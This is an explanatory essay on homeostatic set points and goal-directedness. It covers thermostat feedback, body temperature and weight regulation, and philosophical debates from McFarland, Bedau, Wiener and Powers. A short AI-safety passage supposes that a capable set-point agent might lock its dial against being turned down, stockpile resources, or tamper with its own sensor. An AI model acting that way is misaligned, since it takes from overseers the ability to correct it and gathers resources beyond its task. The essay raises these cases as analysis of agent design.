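# Homeostatic set points and homeostatic agents: goal-seeking without a represented goal, and bounded designs for AI

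## How a thermostat holds a temperature, and three grades of goal pursuit

A set point is the value near which a system holds some quantity. A thermostat set to 20 degrees has one, and so, on the usual account, does the human body, which stays close to 37 degrees in cold and hot weather. A homeostatic agent is an animal, robot or program that acts to keep a few internal quantities, such as battery charge or the water in its blood, close to their set points. Physiologists and engineers worked out most of the underlying theory in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. Philosophers became interested in it because a thermostat seems to be the simplest thing that might have a goal, and they have found it hard to settle whether it does. More recently, some researchers in AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, have argued that an agent with a target it can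 fully meet would be safer than one for which more is always better.

### A heated room

The basic mechanism is what engineers call negative feedback, in which a device measures a quantity, compares it with a target, and acts to reduce the difference. The psychologist Gary Cziko, in *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose*, explains it with a car's cruise control. When the driver presses a button at 65 miles per hour, an electrical signal in the device, called the reference signal, begins to represent that speed. A sensor, the speedometer, provides a signal for the actual speed, and a comparator subtracts this from the reference signal to get the error. If the car is doing 70, the error is minus 5, and the throttle closes a little. If the car slows below 65 on a hill, the error becomes positive and the throttle opens. The feedback is called "negative" because it always opposes the deviation.

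A heated room has the same loop, with numbers simple enough to check by hand. Suppose the heater gives out 9 units of heat an hour for each degree by which the room falls short of 20, and the room loses 1 unit an hour for each degree by which it is warmer than the air outside. With T for the room's temperature:

heater output = 9 × (20 − T)

heat loss = T − outside temperature

Suppose it is 0 degrees outside and the room starts at 10. The heater supplies 90 units of heat while the walls lose 10, so the room warms quickly. At 17 degrees the heater supplies 27 units and the walls lose 17, so the room warms more slowly. At 18 degrees the heater supplies 18 units and the walls lose 18, so the temperature stops changing. If visitors warm the room to 19, the heater drops to 9 units while the loss rises to 19, so the room cools back to 18 once they leave.

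Setting output equal to loss gives T = 18 + (outside temperature ÷ 10). If the outside temperature falls ten degrees, to −10, the room settles at 17, one degree lower than before. For comparison, the last column of the table gives the room's temperature with a heater that burns at a constant 18 units.

| Outside | Room with feedback | Heater output | Room with a constant heater |
|---|---|---|---|
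| 10 | 19 | 9 | 28 |
| 0 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| −10 | 17 | 27 | 8 |

The room never quite reaches 20 when it is colder than 20 outside, because the heater's output is proportional to how far the room is below 20. At exactly 20 the heater would give out nothing and the room would start to cool, so some shortfall has to remain. A stronger response shrinks the shortfall without removing it. With 99 units per degree instead of 9, the room would settle at 19.8 when it is freezing outside. The room temperature can therefore differ from the set point, and Cziko allows for this by writing that the two signals end up the same "or very nearly so". Engineers can close the gap by adding a correction that keeps growing for as long as any error remains. Many household thermostats use a cruder method, switching the furnace fully on and off, so the temperature moves up and down around the dial setting.

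The heater copes with cold weather without measuring the outside temperature, because the cold lowers T. Cziko makes the same point about cruise control, which holds a car's speed even though it cannot detect a headwind, a heavy trailer, a leaking tire or a fouled spark plug.

The drawback is that the thermostat depends entirely on its sensor. If a nearby candle makes it read 2 degrees too high, the heater responds to T + 2, and with 0 degrees outside the room settles at 16.2. The 2-degree sensor error has lowered the room's temperature by 1.8 degrees, nearly twice the drop caused by a ten-degree fall in the outdoor temperature. As Cziko puts it, a control system controls what it senses. This is a nuisance in a wall thermostat but a much bigger problem in an agent that can reach its own sensor.

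Living bodies regulate themselves in a similar way, using their own chemistry. In the nineteenth century, the French physiologist Claude Bernard described how the body regulates its interior, and the American physiologist Walter Cannon later coined the word "homeostasis" for Bernard's principle, as the psychologist David Marks recounts in *A General Theory of Behaviour I*. Homeostasis means keeping internal quantities, such as temperature, blood sugar, acidity and carbon dioxide, within the range that a living thing, or a machine modelled on one, needs. It involves behaviour as well as chemistry, since a cold animal both shivers and looks for shelter. Satinoff's *A Reevaluation of the Concept of the Homeostatic Organization of Temperature Regulation* describes the traditional reading, on which an animal with a deficit acts to reduce it, and its goal is some ideal state. But a steady value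 is weak evidence for a stored ideal, because it may be a settling point, the value at which opposing processes happen to balance.

### McFarland's grades

Cziko points out that Cannon's book on homeostasis, *The Wisdom of the Body*, has no index entry for "purpose". The physiologists explained regulation well but said very little about whether it amounts to pursuing a goal. David McFarland, an Oxford specialist in animal behaviour, supplied terms for that question in *Guilty Robots, Happy Dogs* (2008), a book on the minds of animals and machines. It sorts systems into goal-achieving, goal-seeking and goal-directed.

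A goal-achieving system changes its behaviour once it reaches the goal, for instance by stopping. By definition, it need not steer toward the goal. *Goal attaining systems* (2011), a reader's short blog summary of the book, gives a doorbell buzzer as an example. In an old electric buzzer, current pulls a metal arm, and the arm's movement breaks the circuit. The break stops the pull, and the buzzer has no other way of recognising that it has reached the goal.

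A goal-seeking system, in McFarland's words, works toward a goal "without the goal being represented within the system" (quoted in *Guilty Robots*, another blog discussion of the book). The 2011 summary gives the example of a marble spinning in a bowl, which comes to rest at the bottom because of the bowl's shape. Some philosophers would not call this pursuing a goal. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022), a philosopher's survey of when biologists may speak of goals, reports that Ernest Nagel, writing in the 1970s, added a condition to the definition of goal-directedness to exclude such marbles, because he thought they merely obey a simple physical law.

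Portia spiders are a better example than the marble. They detour around obstacles to reach their prey, losing sight of it on the way, and appear to scan the terrain beforehand. Okasha cites experiments that found no planning. At each moment, the presence or absence of horizontal lines in the spider's view determines which way it turns, and this rule happens to produce the most direct route. If that is right, the spider ends up where a planner would without any internal representation of the route. McFarland's "goal-seeking" seems the natural label for this behavior.

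In a goal-directed system, an explicit representation of the goal guides the behaviour. Human planning is the standard example. Someone who means to run the Boston marathon, an example used in *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026), has a mental state that favours actions likely to get them to the finish line over others, and can combine it with whatever they learn about shoes, injuries or the weather. The paper calls this flexible combination with knowledge of the world "perhaps the hallmark" of goal-directed behaviour. Psychologists test for goal-directed behaviour in animals by reward devaluation. They train a rat to press a lever for some food, condition it to dislike that food, and return it to the lever. If the rat keeps pressing, it was acting from habit. If it stops, the researchers take that as evidence that a representation of the outcome had been guiding the pressing.

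The 2011 summary of McFarland's book classes the thermostat as goal-directed rather than goal-seeking, alongside human planning, because it uses feedback control, even though it is a simple device and nobody supposes that it thinks about warmth. A blog reader's list of examples is weak evidence of McFarland's own view, but the classification does fit the definition. The dial setting is a physical part of the device that represents 20 degrees and affects the result of the comparison, whereas the marble contains no such representation.

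The placement fits less well with a stricter passage later in the same book. There McFarland says an explicit representation needs an identifiable physical bearer of the information and a user of the information, most likely a person. A thermostat meets the first requirement. It is doubtful whether a comparator or a switch can count as a user, and if neither can, the only apparent user is the householder.

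McFarland had earlier been even more sceptical. In *Goals, No-Goals and Own Goals* (1989), a debate between three scientists and three philosophers, McFarland took one extreme, questioning whether the scientific study of animal behaviour needs the concept of goal-directed behaviour. Okasha summarises this position as saying that not even human behaviour is truly goal-directed, and that natural selection has programmed people to believe otherwise. As far as Okasha can tell, McFarland held it because he did not believe in mental representations. It is odd that the same author is associated with both a goal-directed thermostat and humans who pursue no goals. The two views are consistent only if a thermostat's representation is much simpler than a belief or a desire, with one signal standing for one temperature and no mind involved. Much of the debate about set points concerns whether such a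 simple representation is enough for having a goal.

### Maximizers

A maximizer is an agent that picks the action with the highest expected score. Each possible outcome has a score, and an action's expected score is the average over its outcomes, weighted by probability, so an action that brings 10 points half the time and nothing otherwise counts as 5. *Literature Review on Goal-Directedness* quotes a similar definition from the AI researcher Rohin Shah, who describes an agent that searches over actions and chooses the one that best achieves something. The idea also appears in the standard AI textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, whose diagrams Dubberly Design Office's *Intelligent Agents and Multi Agent Systems* (2024) reproduces. In one diagram, a "goal-based" agent keeps track of the world and its goals, and chooses an action that will eventually achieve them. The next diagram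 replaces the goals with a box labelled "How happy I will be in such a state", so the agent can rank outcomes by degree instead of only checking whether they meet a goal.

The heated room shows how maximizing differs from regulating. If it is 0 degrees outside and each machine can run at any steady output up to 40 units, the thermostat's rule brings the room to 18 degrees. A maximizer scored on the room's temperature chooses 40 units and heats the room to 40 degrees, and it would go higher with a bigger furnace. A maximizer scored on closeness to 20 degrees chooses 20 units and reaches exactly 20, which is closer than the thermostat gets.

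The thermostat differs from the warmth maximizer in both its target and its method. Its target, "close to 20 degrees", is satiable, meaning that the agent can reach a point where the objective is fully met and more of the same adds nothing or does harm. "As warm as possible" has no such point. The thermostat also follows one fixed rule and compares no alternatives, while a maximizer looks through every action open to it, including ones its designers never thought of. A maximizer that aims at 20 degrees has a satiable target but still searches in this way. Anyone who hopes that set points will make AI systems safer needs to know which of the two differences makes the thermostat harmless.

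### Two disputes

People disagree about whether a set point is a goal. In everyday speech people readily call it one, and some AI writing does the same. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), a paper on what it means to have or lose control of an AI system, mentions a thermostat in passing as a system simple enough to have only one goal. Okasha is warier, because psychological studies suggest that humans tend from a young age to see purpose where there is none, and because the things theorists have classed as goal-directed, from a tadpole turning into a frog to a person writing an article, may have little in common beyond the reaction they provoke in an observer.

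Someone who watches only the room's thermometer will conclude that the system aims at 18 degrees, or at 17 in a colder week. Only by looking inside the thermostat would they find that it is set to 20. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) distinguishes these behavioural and mechanistic ways of looking for goals in AI systems, and finds that both have trouble telling a goal from a more finely specified version of it. Looking inside the thermostat doesn't reveal whether the goal is a room at 20 degrees or a sensor reading of 20. Some writers hold that a regulator pursues a goal that nothing inside it represents, while others hold that the reference signal is the goal.

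The other dispute is about whether an agent built around set points stays within bounds. Supporters can point to the heater, which shuts off at 20 degrees and does nothing to get a bigger furnace. Sceptics can answer that the heater can do only one thing. An agent with more options might lock the dial so that nobody can turn it down, or stockpile ten winters' worth of fuel, to hold the same 20 degrees.

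## The view that a regulator pursues an end it does not represent

A system can keep returning to a state that nothing inside it represents. On one view of set points, a system that does this is pursuing an end, even though the end appears only in an observer's description of the system.

The thermostat's rule was output = 9 × (20 − T), which multiplies out to 180 − 9T. A bare heating element could replace the thermostat. It has no dial, sensor or comparator, only a material that passes less current as it warms, and it gives out 180 units an hour at 0 degrees and 9 fewer for each degree above that. Its output matches the thermostat's at every temperature, so someone who watched only the room could not tell which heater was in it.

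The number 20 can still be recovered as the temperature at which the element's output would reach zero. But an engineer could just as correctly write the rule as 18 + 9 × (18 − T), with a set point of 18 and a standing output of 18 units, or as 27 + 9 × (17 − T), with a set point of 17. All of these are the same straight line, and nothing in the element makes one version more correct than another. The element determines the temperature at which the room settles, but no part of it represents that temperature or compares it with the real one.

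Physiologists have argued for decades about whether animals are built more like the dial or the element.

### Body temperature

In *Thermoregulation*, Romanovsky (2007) argues that independent loops control body temperature. Each response, such as shivering or the widening of blood vessels in the skin, has its own nerve pathways in and out, and starts when its own combination of skin and core temperatures crosses a threshold. In the older account, a network in the brain acts as a thermostat. It averages temperature readings from the skin and the body's core, compares the result with a reference signal, and sends commands to the sweat glands, muscles and blood vessels. Romanovsky rejects this account partly because nobody has found such a network. Instead, Romanovsky follows the physiologist Kobayashi, who holds that a sensory neuron fires once its tip reaches a certain temperature, and that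 the signal passes to the muscle or gland along a chain of neurons, with no part of the chain computing an average.

The loops work together because they all act on the same body. Suppose, with invented numbers, that skin vessels widen above 37.2 degrees, sweating starts above 37.4 and shivering starts below 36.4. A walker warms to 37.3 and the vessels widen. If that sheds enough heat, the temperature stops rising and sweating never begins. In a cold wind the vessels narrow, and shivering starts only if narrowing fails to hold the temperature above 36.4. The walker stays near 37, though no part of the body represents that number. Imeri, in *Thermoregulation as a non-unified system*, a teacher's account of coming to accept this model, compares it to a cane held up by ropes.

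If there is one set point and it moves, every threshold should move with it, whereas on the other account the thresholds can move separately. Romanovsky cites animals in shock from a bacterial toxin, in which the threshold for producing extra heat fell by 2 degrees while the threshold for widening the tail's blood vessels fell by a few tenths of a degree or not at all. Critics answered that a body in shock has to keep its vessels narrow to maintain its blood pressure, so another system had taken control of that response. Romanovsky replies that the reason does not matter, because the thresholds still moved separately, which is what the dispute is about.

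Another test comes from ob/ob mice, which lack the fat hormone leptin and run 1.5 to 2 degrees cooler than their lean littermates. If their set point were simply lower, they should prefer cooler surroundings. But *Leptin*, a review of the hormone's effects, reports that on a floor running from cold to warm they mostly chose the same spot as normal mice. The evidence is not entirely clear, because the lean mice in one study picked unexpectedly low temperatures. Temperature responses also varied independently in rams with fever. *Revisiting Concepts of Thermal Physiology* (Mitchell, Maloney and colleagues, 2025) describes rams whose core temperature rose 2 degrees after an injection of bacterial toxin, while the temperature of the scrotum, which has its own cooling responses, did not rise.

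Mitchell and colleagues keep the phrase "set point" but use it for the threshold of a single response. They explain that a body under strain does not return to this threshold because, although its corrections grow with the size of the deviation and with how fast it is changing, no animal seems to have a correction that keeps growing until the deviation is gone. If an overheated antelope panted itself back to its panting threshold, it would stop panting while still standing in the sun. Its temperature instead settles some way above the threshold, as the heated room settles at 18 and not 20. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that core temperature is a by-product of the processes that balance heat gained against heat lost, not a target.

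They are less opposed to the idea of a combined signal than Romanovsky was in 2007, though. They think the nervous system regulates an integrated temperature of the whole body, skin included, but admit that nobody knows how it constructs one. *Temperature as a Metabolic Signal Linking Neural and Endocrine Circuits*, a review of temperature and energy balance, goes further and describes the preoptic area, a region at the base of the brain, as a functional "comparator". The same review notes that damage there disrupts automatic responses such as shivering but largely spares behaviour such as seeking warmth, which is hard to reconcile with a single comparator for all responses.

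A recent study of fruit-fly larvae suggests how a set point might exist without a stored number. In *Gain Control of Peripheral Input by Core Brain Thermosensors Drives Drosophila Thermoregulation*, Lazopulo, Zlatic and colleagues (2026) found brain neurons that make a larva turn when it warms beyond its preferred temperature. These neurons contain a heat-sensitive protein, and their own temperature changes how much effect signals from the skin have. The researchers say that these neurons establish the set point, and in one sense they do. But they describe cells whose response depends on their temperature, which sounds much more like a working part of the mechanism than a representation of the target temperature.

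There is good evidence against a single master reference signal in mammals. But each control loop still has its own threshold, and someone could call that threshold a small stored reference.

### Body weight

Adult weight looks like another defended value. Speakman, Levitsky and colleagues (2011), in *Set points, settling points and some alternative models*, trace the idea of a set point for body fat to the observations that people take in about as much energy as they use over long periods, and that their fat stores seem to resist being pushed up or down.

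A simpler explanation for the steadiness is that a heavier body burns more energy. Suppose someone burns 30 kilocalories a day for each kilogram of weight and eats 2,100. Their weight will settle at 70 kilograms. If they move somewhere with bigger portions and eat 2,400, it will climb to 80 and stop there. Physiologists call this the dynamic equilibrium model, and Speakman and Hall (2023) note that on this model the regulation of fat around a reference point is an illusion. Weight is then a settling point, like the temperature of the room whose heater burned at a constant 18 units. That room would also cool back to 18 after visitors left, but more slowly than the room with feedback.

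Fernández-Verdejo, Ravussin and Galgani (2025), in *Body weight regulation models in humans*, compare this with several alternatives. One, confusingly called the settling point model, adds active changes in appetite and energy use that are too weak to bring weight all the way back. In the set point model, these changes are strong enough to do so. In the dual-intervention point model, which Levitsky proposed and Speakman developed, weight drifts freely between a lower and an upper limit, and the body resists changes only outside them.

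| Model | Value the body defends | After a period of forced overeating | During a fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic equilibrium | None | Slow return, once old eating habits resume | No active response |
| Set point | One | Appetite and energy use change until weight returns | Similar response in thin and heavy people |
| Dual-intervention point | A lower and an upper limit | Active response only above the upper limit | Stronger response in thin people, who are nearer the lower limit |

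A return to the old weight is therefore weak evidence by itself, and its speed matters more. Fernández-Verdejo and colleagues cite a 1995 study in which volunteers overate for six weeks and then lost, on average, 55% of the gain during six weeks of eating as they liked. A rough calculation suggests this is too fast for a passive process. If an extra kilogram stores about 7,700 kilocalories and burns 30 a day, someone who returned directly to their old diet would lose about 0.4% of the remaining excess each day, or about 15% in six weeks. These assumptions are crude, since part of the gain is water and people who have just gained weight may diet on purpose.

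Drugs called SGLT2 inhibitors avoid the problem of deliberate dieting by making the body lose sugar in the urine, so people lose energy without noticing. They still lose less weight than the missing energy would predict, which suggests that the body compensates for part of the loss.

However, a single, well-defended set point for weight should have prevented the worldwide rise in obesity, from 4.6% of adults in 1980 to 14.0% in 2019. Defenders of the model reply that people with obesity have become resistant to leptin, an appetite-curbing hormone that fat cells release in proportion to the fat they hold. Speakman and others regard this explanation as contrived to save the model.

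The dual-intervention point model explains the rise more naturally. Its lower limit protects against starvation. Its upper limit once protected against predators, which catch slow, heavy animals. After humans stopped being prey, random mutations let the upper limit drift upwards in some families more than in others. When food is abundant, people gain weight towards their own upper limits. There is some evidence for the model, though it is thin. After a 22-hour fast, leptin falls by a larger percentage in lean people than in people with obesity, which fits the model. In an Edinburgh study published in 1963, lean people gained less than people with obesity from the same excess of food, but British and American studies from the 1980s and 1990s found no such difference. Fernández-Verdejo and colleagues fit both results to the model by supposing that food was less tempting in 1950s Edinburgh,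 which they concede is speculative. The main objection is that people with obesity should be far from their lower limit, yet many struggle to lose even 5% of their weight.

It is hard to tell which quantity the body regulates. It could be weight, fat, lean tissue, the carbohydrate stored in muscle and liver, or something nobody has thought of, and most of these rise and fall together. This is a problem for the view that regulators have unrepresented ends, because an observer who cannot find a reference signal has to infer the end from behaviour, and the behaviour fits several. Even the standard example, blood sugar, is disputed. Fernández-Verdejo and colleagues treat blood sugar, which the body keeps between 70 and 100 milligrams per decilitre, as a well-accepted case of regulation around a set point, but *Population correlations do not support the existence of set points* argues against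 set points for both blood sugar and calcium.

### Allostasis

Regulated values also change, as when body temperature rises in a fever or falls in hibernation. The body often adjusts a regulated value in anticipation of need, which is called allostasis. Rats get cold when given alcohol, but Mitchell and colleagues report that if a familiar cue precedes the dose, the rats raise their temperature in advance and do not get cold. People resting in a warm room begin to sweat within 1.5 seconds of starting to exercise, before any part of their body has warmed up.

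The psychologists Ramsay and Woods take such cases to show that regulation relies mostly on learned anticipation, with feedback used only for unexpected disturbances. Mitchell and colleagues disagree. Human newborns can already sweat and adjust the blood flow to their skin within a day of birth, before they have had much chance to learn. Anticipation can also be wrong, and without feedback nothing would correct the error. In one experiment, young women ate hot soups that were identical except for colour, and their ear and toe temperatures differed according to whether the soup was yellow or blue.

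The heating element can illustrate both points. Suppose a light sensor adds 10 units to its output at dusk, so that the rule becomes 190 − 9T at night. If the temperature outside then drops from 0 to −10, the room stays at exactly 18. If the outside temperature stays at 0, the room overshoots to 19. In that case, a constant heater with the same sensor would overshoot by ten degrees.

Allostasis partly supports the view that a regulator does not represent its end. If the value a body defends changes with the hour, the season and the threat of infection, then the body's end cannot be a fixed 37°C. It must be something broader, like staying alive, for which no one has proposed a signal. But allostasis counts against the stronger claim that regulators represent nothing, because the rat's cue represents the coming chill. That cue still represents a disturbance rather than a goal, and the light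 sensor contains no information about 18 degrees. In *Situating homeostasis in organisms*, Bechtel and Bich blame the confusion on the cyberneticists, the mid-twentieth-century theorists of control, who narrowed regulation to negative feedback. They think anticipation fits well with Bernard and Cannon's broader notion, provided one remembers that control takes place within an organism.

### The marble in the bowl

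The most serious objection is that this view attributes ends to too many systems. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, calls this the equilibrium problem. Nagel and other philosophers who wanted a purely behavioural account of goals looked for two signs, plasticity and persistence. A system is plastic if it can reach the goal state from different starting points, and persistent if it compensates for disturbances along the way. The body's regulation of water in the blood has both properties, but so does a marble in a bowl, which rolls to the bottom from any side and rolls back when nudged.

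Saying that the marble has a goal would, as Nagel saw, make the word apply to nearly every process and so distinguish nothing. Bedau adds that a faulty regulator would count as aiming at whatever wrong value it now holds, so the thermostat with a candle beside its sensor would have the goal of a room at 16.2 degrees. Saying that goals depend on human interest does not help either. There are surely undiscovered living things whose goals interest no one, and caring deeply about a marble does not give it a goal.

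To exclude cases like a marble in a bowl, Nagel required a goal-directed system to have several variables that can change independently of one another. Bedau answers with a series of pendulums. If the bob hangs from a rubber band whose length varies with the temperature, independent variables govern it. If the bob is steel and has a magnet under it, two independent forces pull it back. Neither pendulum is any more goal-directed than an ordinary one. Nagel also proposed that the balance must come from the way the system is put together, and not from the laws of nature alone. A governor on a steam engine meets this condition because it holds the engine's speed only while it is connected. But the marble meets it too, because a bowl returns a marble only while the bowl is intact. Bedau's last example is very complicated but still a pendulum. It hangs from a balloon over an electromagnet powered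 by a distant waterfall, and the number of cars on the Golden Gate Bridge sets the temperature of its rubber band.

If complexity doesn't distinguish goal-seeking systems from others, energy might. When someone pushes a marble up the side of a bowl, the energy that brings it back comes from the push. A thermostat-controlled heater makes up for a cold night by burning fuel. A goal-seeking system might therefore be one that draws more or less energy from a separate supply as the disturbance changes. Burning fuel is not enough, since a constant heater does that too, as does Bedau's last pendulum in its way. The thermostat-controlled heater meets this condition because it gives out more heat on a colder night, while the marble and the constant heater do not. But a star also meets it, and few people would say that the sun is trying to stay the same size. When a star's core is compressed, its fuel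 burns faster, and the extra heat pushes the core back out.

Another answer is historical. On the selected-effect theory of function, a trait's function is whatever it did that caused natural selection to favour it. Shivering clearly has a function on this theory, and the marble doesn't, since nothing selected it for rolling to the bottom. The heater has one only if a designer's choice counts as selection, and in that case so does a marble that someone has put in a bowl to make an instrument. The theory has two problems. First, an identical heating element that came together by accident would hold the room at the same temperature but have no function, so whether it had an end would depend on something that no inspection of the device could reveal. Second, a regulator's function can differ from its goal. Okasha discusses plankton that move up and down through the day and so keep the light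 around them roughly constant. Experimenters can use lamps to show that the plankton track light, but the behaviour probably evolved because it keeps them away from predators. Selection therefore explains why the plankton have the regulator without identifying the value that it holds.

Bedau proposes that the marble has no goal because nothing benefits from where it comes to rest. If the marble and bowl were an animal's organ of balance, the marble would move exactly as before, but its resting place would matter to the animal, and it would be part of something with goals. Bedau treats having a beneficiary as a necessary condition for goals, not a full definition of them. The condition assumes that some things, such as plants, can be better or worse off, and that others, such as the whirlpool in a draining bath, cannot.

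Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, offer a way to explain that difference without appealing to value. Unlike rocks and tables, organisms need a steady supply of energy to keep existing, and they use it to rebuild the parts that obtain it. On their account, a part's function is whatever it does that the rest of the organism needs to keep going. The heart's function is to pump blood because the liver and lungs would fail without it, and the heart would then fail too. Error therefore does not depend on an observer, since a heart that pumps too slowly endangers the system that maintains it. Whirlpools are the hard case because they too last only as long as energy flows through them. Barandiaran and Rama distinguish them from organisms because organisms produce their own components and boundary, though they acknowledge that others dispute where the line falls.

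The marble correctly fails this test, because the bowl lasts just as long wherever the marble lies. A mammal's temperature regulation passes, but the heater fails, because it keeps working whether the room is at 18 degrees or 8. The self-maintenance test therefore preserves the view for living bodies but not for the heater, the example that made the view seem so clear. A defender could treat the heater and the householder as one system, as Bedau does with people who use a marble in a bowl to check whether a surface is steady. The heater then does serve an end, but the end belongs to the householder, who represents a warm room.

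## The view that a set point is itself a goal

When someone sets a thermostat to 20 degrees, part of the device comes to stand for that temperature, and it still does after the person leaves. Many control engineers think this is enough to give the thermostat a goal of its own. The best-known defenders of this view disagree about where the goal is, and some are closer to the opposing view than they seem.

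### Purpose as control by error

The modern version of the idea grew out of a failed weapons project. During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. *The Birth of Cybernetics*, a modern introduction to the field, credits the project with leading Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour in terms of systems that reduce the gap between a current state and an intended one. Wiener and Bigelow wrote a short paper on the subject with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth.

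*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) first divides behaviour by the source of its energy. Behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy, and passive if the energy comes directly from whatever acted on the object, as when someone throws a stone. The marble in the bowl is passive by this definition, so the question of whether it has a purpose does not arise.

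Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) call active behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to some final condition. They admit that "may be interpreted" is vague, and defend the concept by pointing to voluntary action. Someone who decides to drink from a glass chooses to drink, not which muscles to contract, and they take this to be a physiological fact. Most machines have no purpose in this sense. A clock runs in an orderly way but doesn't work toward a final condition, and a gun can serve a purpose but can equally well be fired at random. By contrast, they call a torpedo that steers itself toward its target "intrinsically purposeful".

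They then narrow the definition, calling behaviour "teleological" only if it is controlled by the remaining error, the difference between the object's current state and the final state. A snake's strike at a frog doesn't qualify, because it is over before any signal from the frog could correct it. Defining teleology by the error avoids the traditional objection to purpose in science, that a future event cannot cause a present one, since the error already exists when the system responds to it. *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation*, an essay on the same feedback loop, also distinguishes goal-directed behaviour from the metaphysical idea of final causes, and blames a narrow-minded school of psychology for confusing them.

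The 1943 paper also offers some evidence that people and machines share the mechanism. A machine that chases a moving light and corrects too strongly will overshoot back and forth in growing swings until it misses. Patients with damage to the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain, have a very similar problem when they lift a glass of water. The hand swings more and more widely as the glass nears the mouth, and the water spills. Rosenblueth and colleagues therefore suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control feedback in purposeful movement. The comparison is only an analogy, but it led to a claim that physiologists could test.

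However, this account does not require a stored set point. Rosenblueth and colleagues deliberately ignore what is inside the object, and an observer interprets the final state as the purpose. The heating element with no dial behaves just as the thermostat does, so by this definition it has a purpose if the thermostat does. Saying that the set point itself is the goal requires looking inside the device.

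### The reference signal

In his collection of papers *Living Control Systems*, William Powers, an engineer and physicist who spent decades trying to persuade psychologists to take up control theory, considers a machine that turns a valve to keep a factory's steam at the right pressure. If its builder wires the pressure sensor straight to the motor that turns the valve, the machine will drive the sensor's signal to zero, which is useless to a factory that needs steam. The builder therefore adds a reference signal, a second voltage for the sensor's voltage to match, which Powers takes to represent the intended pressure.

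Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, writes of living things: "Another name for a natural reference signal is purpose." The psychologist Richard Marken, who took up the theory, recalls in *The Study of Living Control Systems* that William James could describe purposeful behaviour but could not explain it, because a future goal seemed unable to cause present behaviour. The theory seemed to solve this problem by treating the goal as a signal already in the system. Marken (2008), in *Doing Research on Purpose*, calls the reference a "present time representation of intended end".

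Marken's slides also give the mathematics, in two equations that hold at the same time:

perceived value = output + disturbance

output = gain × (reference − perceived value)

Solving them together gives:

perceived value = (gain × reference + disturbance) ÷ (gain + 1)

The heated room is an example, with a gain of 9 and the outside temperature as the disturbance. When the gain is very large, the output almost exactly cancels the disturbance. This is why Powers insists that a control system does not control its own output. The furnace has to run at whatever rate offsets the weather, so the thermostat's purpose shows in the steady room temperature.

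Powers tested this on people. A volunteer held a stick and watched a short bar of light on a screen, while a computer added a slowly changing random number to the effect of the stick. The volunteer could see the bar but not this disturbance. Asked to hold the bar level with the middle of the screen for a minute, practised volunteers kept it there to within about 2% of the full scale, and the stick's movements were a mirror image of the disturbance. The stick's position usually had a correlation above 0.99 with the disturbance but below 0.1 with the bar's position. When Marken ran the same disturbance twice, the stick movements in the two runs were closely correlated (0.97), but the bar movements were not (0.03). These results are hard to explain if the sight of the bar simply triggers the movement.

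More relevant to the dispute about goals, volunteers did equally well when Powers asked them to hold the bar in "some other position" of their own choosing. With four bars on the screen, each with its own disturbance, they could pick any one and hold it still. They could also pick something more abstract, such as keeping two bars level with each other while both moved up and down, although most were baffled at first when asked to find such a thing.

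This does not prove that anyone has a reference signal in their head. Powers defines the reference value in these experiments as the bar's position when the computer adds nothing, and anything stable has such a value, including the room with the heating element. But the volunteers could also change the value while the screen, the stick and the computer stayed the same. Powers treats an adjustable constant in the rule that links a system's input to its output as the observable evidence of an inner purpose. For instance, turning the thermostat's dial from 20 to 22 changes its rule from 180 − 9T to 198 − 9T. In the heating element, the material fixes the constant at 180.

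Powers also stresses that organisms adjust their own reference signals. Wiener's diagram of a control system shows the reference signal as an input from outside, which is correct for a gun turret or a thermostat. Psychologists took this input to be a stimulus, a mistake that Powers thinks set them back decades. As Cziko explains in *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose*, a cruise control has buttons that change its target speed, but a passenger can only ask a human driver to slow down, and the driver may speed up instead to annoy the passenger.

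### McCarthy's thermostat

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", distinguishes between when it is legitimate to say that a machine believes or wants something and when it is useful. It is legitimate when the statement gives the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps someone understand, predict or repair the machine.

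McCarthy's example is a thermostat that turns the heat on when the room is a degree below the setting and off when it is a degree above. McCarthy gives it three possible beliefs (the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK, but no beliefs about the weather or whether the heat is on. McCarthy grants that people can understand a thermostat without ascribing beliefs or goals to it, and that doing so is partly a provocation, but maintains that the ascription is legitimate.

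The philosopher John Searle found this funny. Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) reprints his story of asking McCarthy what beliefs his thermostat had and getting the three beliefs in reply. Searle admired McCarthy's courage. The joke doesn't address the limits McCarthy put on the claim. For instance, McCarthy says we need not suppose that the thermostat understands "too cold", because that phrase's structure belongs to human language, not the device.

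The usefulness of ascribing beliefs to a thermostat is easier to see when something breaks. McCarthy's house was too hot upstairs, and the household wondered whether the upstairs thermostat "believed" it was cold there or the furnace thermostat "believed" the water was cold. Both thermostats were fine, and the cause was a stuck valve. Talking about beliefs had still given them a short list of possible faults before anyone opened up the equipment. McCarthy would even say that a thermostat with its wires cut still knows whether the room is too cold, because that description would help whoever repairs it.

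McCarthy's view doesn't require the thermostat to store a goal, though. One version of his description includes a separate belief about what the temperature should be, and he says it is unclear whether this version is better. Someone could describe the heating element in at least the simpler of these terms. For McCarthy, the thermostat has a goal because people are entitled to describe it as having one, which is a much weaker claim than Powers's.

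### Thermostats and language models

You On AI Field Guide's *Goal-Directed Agency*, a secondary source, attributes to the psychologist Michael Tomasello the argument that a thermostat has goal-directed agency because it has a target, perceives the temperature, compares the two and acts to reduce the difference. According to the same source, he argues that current AI systems lack this agency, however sophisticated their computations are. The abstract of Tomasello's *How to make artificial agents more like natural agents* (2025) proposes that AI designers could learn from the series of increasingly complex forms of agency in the animals on the evolutionary line to humans, but it mentions neither thermostats nor language models.

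The general idea behind the comparison has firmer support. Tomasello (2025) writes in *Agency and Intentionality* that nature builds some organisms as feedback control systems, which pursue goals, decide how to pursue them in the current situation and monitor whether their behaviour is working. A thermostat has feedback but decides almost nothing, so by this description it is at best a minimal agent.

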